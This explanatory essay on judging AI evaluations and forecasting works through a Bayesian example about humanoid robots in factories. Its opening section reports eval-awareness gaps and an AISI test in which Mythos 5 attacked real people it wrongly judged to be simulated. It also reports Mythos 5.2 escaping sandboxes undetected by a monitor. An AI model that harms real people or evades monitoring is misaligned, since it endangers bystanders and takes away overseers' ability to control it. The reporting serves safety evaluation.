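Tests can also make models look worse than they are in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning or restriction and has to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct explanation and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. The models had apparently been trying to satisfy a test that they misunderstood. Taking a fixed amount off every score therefore wouldn't correct for the problem.

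Bad behaviour in a test deserves to be taken seriously even when the model thought that nothing was real, because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones in a test can make the same mistake in use. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

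Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A developer can at least measure the effect of such recognition by running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, and publish the difference. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 discusses how often the model noticed tests but has little on how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because noticing tests is a problem for evaluators only if it changes how the model behaves.

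Observing models in real use avoids artificial tasks, but it depends on observers noticing what the models do. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model was following instructions and its usual safeguards were off, so these figures do not show how often it would do this unprompted. They do suggest that "full incident reports" about such agents may omit incidents that nobody noticed.

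### How safe is safe enough

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to use a system. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city and driverless cars would kill 60, but 15 of the 60 would be road workers whom a human driver would have avoided. Someone who wants the fewest deaths will want the cars immediately, while someone else may think it wrong to put road workers in new danger so that other people can be safer. Further testing would make the numbers more precise but would not resolve this disagreement.

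People also differ in how much worse they think a failure is than a missed benefit. Let *p* be the chance that a system works as hoped, *B* the benefit if it does and *C* the harm if it does not. Using the system is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). Someone who thinks the harm would be as large as the benefit needs *p* to be above 50%, while someone who thinks it would be nine times as large needs *p* to be above 90%. If both put *p* at 80%, only the first will favour using the system, and they will sound like an optimist and a sceptic although their forecasts are identical.

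In breast screening, a long enough trial could estimate how many lives AI saves and how many women it leads to have unnecessary treatment. People could still disagree about how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each life saved. In war, some people object to letting software choose human targets even if it would make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Experts on radar or neural networks have no special authority on such questions, which regulators, courts, voters and the people at risk should decide. But experts can help by admitting when their objection is of this kind. Someone who would oppose an autonomous weapon at any error rate should say so, because otherwise its developers will keep running tests that cannot change that person's mind.

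## How a forecaster should weigh the two sides

Investors, regulators and factory managers often have to act before there is enough evidence to settle a dispute. They can still check how well optimists and sceptics have forecast AI in the past, and which questions each got wrong.

### Who has forecast AI well

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who took the leaders' six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

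| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
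| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and original work. Sceptics usually make the same argument about benchmarks, and it was wrong in mathematics.

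Todd also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as a small one because it is only two percentage points. Forecasters who count percentage points will therefore expect too little from a system with a very low score.

Todd's scoring covers a period of unusually fast progress, so it makes anyone who always expects fast progress look more accurate than they are. Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. Forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) but too low on simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists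 predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

Expertise is not a reliable guide to who will be right either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

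### Four speeds

The people who underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks were mostly right that it would not yet have a large effect on GDP or jobs. Raising all their forecasts by the same factor would have improved the benchmark forecasts but made the economic ones worse.

Brooks offers an explanation in his essay on time scales. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and then improvements may arrive about every six months. Hype can build in less than a year. Mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and changing the whole economy takes more than 50. His example for software is Unix. Bell Labs began developing the operating system in 1969, and companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft did not adopt Linux, a free descendant of Unix, until 2012.

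Optimists who confuse these speeds expect adoption too soon, while sceptics can wrongly conclude from slow adoption that the research has stalled.

Brooks's figures describe what has usually happened, but some technologies have spread much faster. He admits he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calculates that flights grew 38% a year for eight years, which is very high for any complex technology. The $100 billion in AI revenue also came sooner than superforecasters expected, although a company can pay for AI long before reorganising its work around it.

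A forecaster should track each expert's accuracy separately for each kind of question. Company leaders' predictions about AI models were only a little early, but executives' predictions about driverless cars were badly wrong. Brooks expected one driverless taxi service to arrive later than it did, but he will probably be right about how many cities have driverless taxis.

### Interests and experience

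Google DeepMind wants robot makers to use its models, and Apptronik, its partner in the factory test described below, sells robots. Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories and could lose customers to makers of humanoids. These interests don't make their claims false, but a claim is weak evidence if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. The head of a robot company, for example, would probably say that robots are nearly ready even if they weren't.

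Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. In July 2026 Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, said that true dexterity remained a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. At an industry event in late 2025, several founders of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a failed hand-held computer that was the right idea but came before the technology was good enough.

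Experience can bias people too. Brooks has worked in AI for 50 years, and his earlier company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018. Few people know more about how robots fail in use. But he has also watched many waves of excitement fade, and he dismisses much of today's sales pitch as the one he used in 1998, so he may be too quick to assume that this wave will fade as well. Someone who started in AI in 2022 has seen little except fast progress and may be too quick to assume that it will continue.

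One way to use such experience without inheriting the bias is to ask experts for the mechanism behind their judgment. Engineers can test a claim like "These robots cannot feel how hard they are gripping," whereas "I have seen this before" is hard to check.

### The case that humanoid robots are nearly ready

The rest of this section works through the open question of when humanoid robots will do general factory work without helpers on site.

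Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (10 November 2026) announced DeepMind's latest *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with a 96% success rate.

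智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% with the previous model to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). If he is right, the robots kept most of their skill in the move to real use, where sceptics expect demonstrated skills to fail.

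General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, a job much like factory work. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all of them together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

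Results on real robots are improving quickly as well. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% in November, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into an index. On this index, the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed older model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits when people think the field is moving fast, but XDOF's results point the same way.

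### What these results leave out

The 96% is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the test or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the robots succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between about 95% and 97%. Several outlets reported the figure, but all got it from Google, so a forecaster should count their reports as one source.

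Even if the 96% figure is exact, it may be too low. Suppose a robot handles one bracket every 30 seconds. It would handle 960 in an eight-hour shift and get about 38 wrong, and someone would have to stand nearby to correct it. At 99.9% it would get about one wrong per shift.

The fastest-improving systems are also slow and expensive. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model completes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, in a year the model will complete nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. At that rate, a robot would complete 20 tasks an hour and cost $240 an hour, far more than a factory worker. The projection assumes no improvement except fewer failures, so cheaper or faster models would lower the cost further.

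Specialised robot models, such as the one in the Mercedes test, are still improving at the slower two-year pace, according to Playground. The recent acceleration therefore comes mostly from a different kind of model than the one that worked in a factory. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the September model on 12 benchmarks, giving it up to ten times the usual number of steps. The paper concluded that the model was largely competent at controlling robots but not yet practical to use.

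### Brooks's objections

Brooks's main argument is about touch. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), the slides for a talk, he argues that robotics is really about choosing which forces to apply and when, though newcomers think it is about choosing a robot's motions. A video of someone folding a shirt shows where the hands go but not how hard they press. He believes companies training robots on such videos are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. The simulated robots' failures with laundry and dishes are consistent with this, though a model can fail at laundry for other reasons. The unfolded T-shirt counts somewhat against his view.

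Brooks's safety argument concerns robots that walk. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power while balancing may fall on the person who pressed the button. The arms of Rethink's robots could similarly drop on someone, and the company solved this with a circuit that used the motors as brakes. Brooks thinks someone could invent an equivalent for walking robots, but that nobody has. Lighter robots do less harm when they fall but can't carry as much.

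Software can keep robots away from people, but it may also reduce how much work the robots do. In July, The Next Web described a DeepMind model that stops a robot when a person comes close and restarts it only when the area is empty. On a crowded factory floor, such a robot might stand still for much of the day.

Brooks also distrusts the videos that humanoid companies publish of robots handling objects by themselves. He wrote at the start of 2026 that in every in-person demonstration he knew of, someone was controlling the robot remotely, and that the robots had done no practical work. The Mercedes test weakens these objections, since sorting brackets for a production line is practical work and the reports describe the robots as autonomous. The test does little to answer his points about walking, falling or short battery life, because the model controlled only the arms and hands.

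Brooks predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He could be right even if factories fill with humanoids, because sorting brackets does not require hands as good as a person's. His forecast and the optimists' are partly about different things, so a forecaster needs a question that the two sides would answer differently.

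### Writing the question

Here is one possible resolution criterion. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but both sides should agree on them before giving probabilities.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scale | At least 300 humanoid robots, in three or more factories that their maker does not own |
| Robot | Two arms and an upright body, able to move between workstations built for people; wheels allowed |
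| Work | In each factory, at least ten tasks that people used to do, two of them with soft or flexible parts |
| Reliability | At least 99.9% of attempts succeed |
| Human help | Nobody on site frees, resets or corrects a robot during a shift; scheduled maintenance and remote advice allowed, remote steering not allowed |
| Time | Twelve months in a row, ending by 31 December 2031 |
| Judge | An auditor whom both sides trust reads the logs and reports only yes or no |

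The line about wheels matters because Brooks expects companies to give humanoids wheels, and often simple grippers, while still calling them humanoids. Without it, a fleet of wheeled robots in 2031 would start a new argument about whether the forecast had come true. The line about soft parts prevents a company from meeting the criterion with ten versions of the bracket task.

### Choosing a starting point

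A forecaster should next choose a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to show how often such things happen in time. Three classes seem reasonable.

Driverless cars, which are machines that move among people, took 13 years to get from a contest to a public service. Similarly, Brooks's rule of thumb is that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine. A forecaster who relies on these cases might start with a 5% probability for 2031.

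Software is the most favourable class. In about three years, AI agents went from fixing about 2% of the faults in a coding benchmark to writing most of one company's production code. Someone who thinks robotics is now mainly a software problem might start at 50%.

Robots in factories and warehouses fall in between. The owner can fence off an area, improve the lighting and choose the tasks, which nobody can do on a public street. Rethink sold thousands of robots for use in such conditions. But the question here is about robots that do a wide range of tasks without helpers, which is much harder than repeating one job. A starting point of 20% seems reasonable, though this and the other numbers in this example are only illustrative.

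A forecaster should choose the reference class before looking at the latest demonstration. Otherwise an impressive video can count twice, first by making software seem the natural comparison and then as evidence.

### Updating on a demonstration

*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Call a world "ready" if robots will meet the criterion by the end of 2031, and "unready" if they will not. Let *p* be the starting probability of a ready world, *a* the chance of seeing the evidence in a ready world, and *b* the chance of seeing it in an unready one. After seeing the evidence, the probability of a ready world is

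*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the evidence is a successful demonstration like the one at Mercedes. In a ready world, somebody would very probably have managed one by now, so let *a* be 90%. But such demonstrations are also common in unready worlds, because a company can choose an easy part, practise for weeks and announce the result only if it is good. Let *b* be 60%. Starting from 20%, the calculation is

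0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The demonstration deserves some weight, but not much. Now suppose that robots on one production line worked for three months with nobody on site to help them. That would be likely in a ready world (80%) and rare in an unready one (10%), because three months on a real line would expose most of the problems that a short test can avoid. From the same starting point,

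0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%.

If the robots are ready, the demonstration is more likely than the three months of work, but it changes the forecast less. The size of the change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, *a*/*b*, which is 1.5 for the demonstration and 8 for the three months of work. An optimist who stresses that ready robots would surely pass a test is talking about *a*, and a sceptic who replies that unready robots could pass it too is talking about *b*, so both can be right.

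A forecaster who sees the demonstration and later the three months of work should end up close to 67%, not multiply the two ratios and arrive at 75%. Nearly every company that runs robots unassisted for three months will have held a successful demonstration first, so the demonstration adds almost nothing to the evidence from the three months of work.

The forecaster should also lower the forecast if the three months of work haven't happened by the time they were expected. The probability of that is 20% if the AI is ready and 90% if it isn't, so the forecast falls from 20% to about 5%. People who raise their forecasts after every success but don't lower them when an expected success fails to appear will become more optimistic whatever the facts.

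### How the answer moves

The choice of reference class changes the result more than the demonstration does.

| Starting point | After the demonstration | After three unassisted months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (driverless cars) | 7% | 30% |
| 20% (factory and warehouse robots) | 27% | 67% |
| 50% (software) | 60% | 89% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about what the Mercedes test means and still give forecasts of 7% and 60%. It would be more useful for them to argue about whether factory robots resemble cars or software than about the 96% figure. Stronger evidence, such as three months without assistance, would raise their forecasts to 30% and 89% but would not close the gap.

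Recent progress should also raise the forecast. Suppose a speed-up like the one since September is 60% likely if AI is ready and 30% likely if it isn't. That would raise a 20% forecast to 33%. Counting the demonstration as independent evidence would raise it further, to 43%. But better AI models may have caused both the speed-up and the demonstration's result, so the forecast should probably be between 33% and 43%.

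How much the speed-up matters depends on whether it will last. On XDOF's test, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) nearly tripled in two months. If they kept growing at that rate, the robots would reach a 99.9% success rate in about 14 months. By Brooks's rule, it would take at least ten years from the first solid demonstration. The 14-month figure is based on two data points and an average over very different tasks, and the last failures may not disappear as fast as the first ones did. Brooks's ten years are based on robots that did not have today's AI models. Neither number is a good forecast, but to judge which is closer, a forecaster can track how long robots take to go from 90% to 99% success on a single task.

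### Separate forecasts for ability, reliability and adoption

The answer to the question about factories depends on whether the robots can do the tasks, can do them reliably without help, and are worth buying. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that they will have the ability in time, a 50% chance that they will be reliable enough if they have the ability, and a 50% chance that enough factories will use them if both are true. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance that all three will happen.

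The demonstration is mostly evidence about ability. If it raises the probability of ability from 80% to 95%, the total rises only to about 24%. Three months of unassisted work would make ability almost certain and might raise reliability to 90%, for a total of 45%. This is well below the 67% from Bayes' rule because the chance of adoption is still 50%. To get 67%, the forecaster would have to believe that the three months also raise the chance of adoption to about 75%. That might be true if a factory had paid for the robots and ordered more, but not if the maker had provided them free to get publicity.

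When a forecast is split into steps, the second and third probabilities have to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If robots are reliable by 2030, they are probably also getting cheaper, so the chance of adoption in that case is higher than it looks today. Sceptics who forget this can multiply several cautious numbers and get a probability that is far too low.

A forecaster also has to use a timeline for the right stage of adoption. Three hundred robots in three factories would be an early stage. Brooks's estimates of 20 years for adoption at scale and 50 years for changing the economy are about much later stages, so they are weak grounds for doubting this forecast. They are much better grounds for doubting the robot company chief who, according to Brooks, expected humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030.

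### When to average the experts

Averaging is a good default when several people have answered the same question and nobody knows whose judgement is best. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance and another gives 50%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the error, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, the two experts score 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09. In both cases the average forecast scores 0.04 better than a randomly chosen expert would on average, but worse than the better expert.

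Combining forecasts improves accuracy enough that people complain when only one side of a comparison does it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compared AI models with superforecasters, and a reader objected that it was unfair to compare a single model's forecast with the combined forecast of a group.

Averaging opinions helps most when people make different mistakes. Ten sceptics who have all read Brooks's blog, or ten optimists who have all watched the same video, do not provide ten independent opinions.

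Averaging helps less when the experts disagree about how the world works. The same post describes a dispute between two commentators, Nate Silver and Tyler Cowen, about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and Cowen one to two. The average is about seven years, which neither of them believes. It would be more useful to ask what Cowen expects to happen next year that Silver does not.

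The robot dispute is similar. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic agree that the chance of meeting the criterion is 60% if robots can learn to handle soft parts reliably without new kinds of hands or touch sensors, and 5% if they cannot. The optimist thinks there is a 90% chance that they can, and so forecasts about 55%. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance, and forecasts about 11%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 33%, but if they could settle the question about soft parts, both would move to 60% or both to 5%.

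Brooks and the optimist do not have to wait until 2031 to make progress on their disagreement. Playground reports that the best systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, and that the leader's odds on them then rose 21-fold in three months. This favours the optimist, although a robot can do well on a benchmark without succeeding 999 times in 1,000. The two could choose a few tasks with cloth or cable, have an independent laboratory test the best robots every three months, and count the failures. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% within a year or two, Brooks's ten years for each extra nine of reliability is much too slow for this kind of work. If it stays near 10% while the robots improve at everything else, the optimist should take Brooks's argument about touch more seriously.
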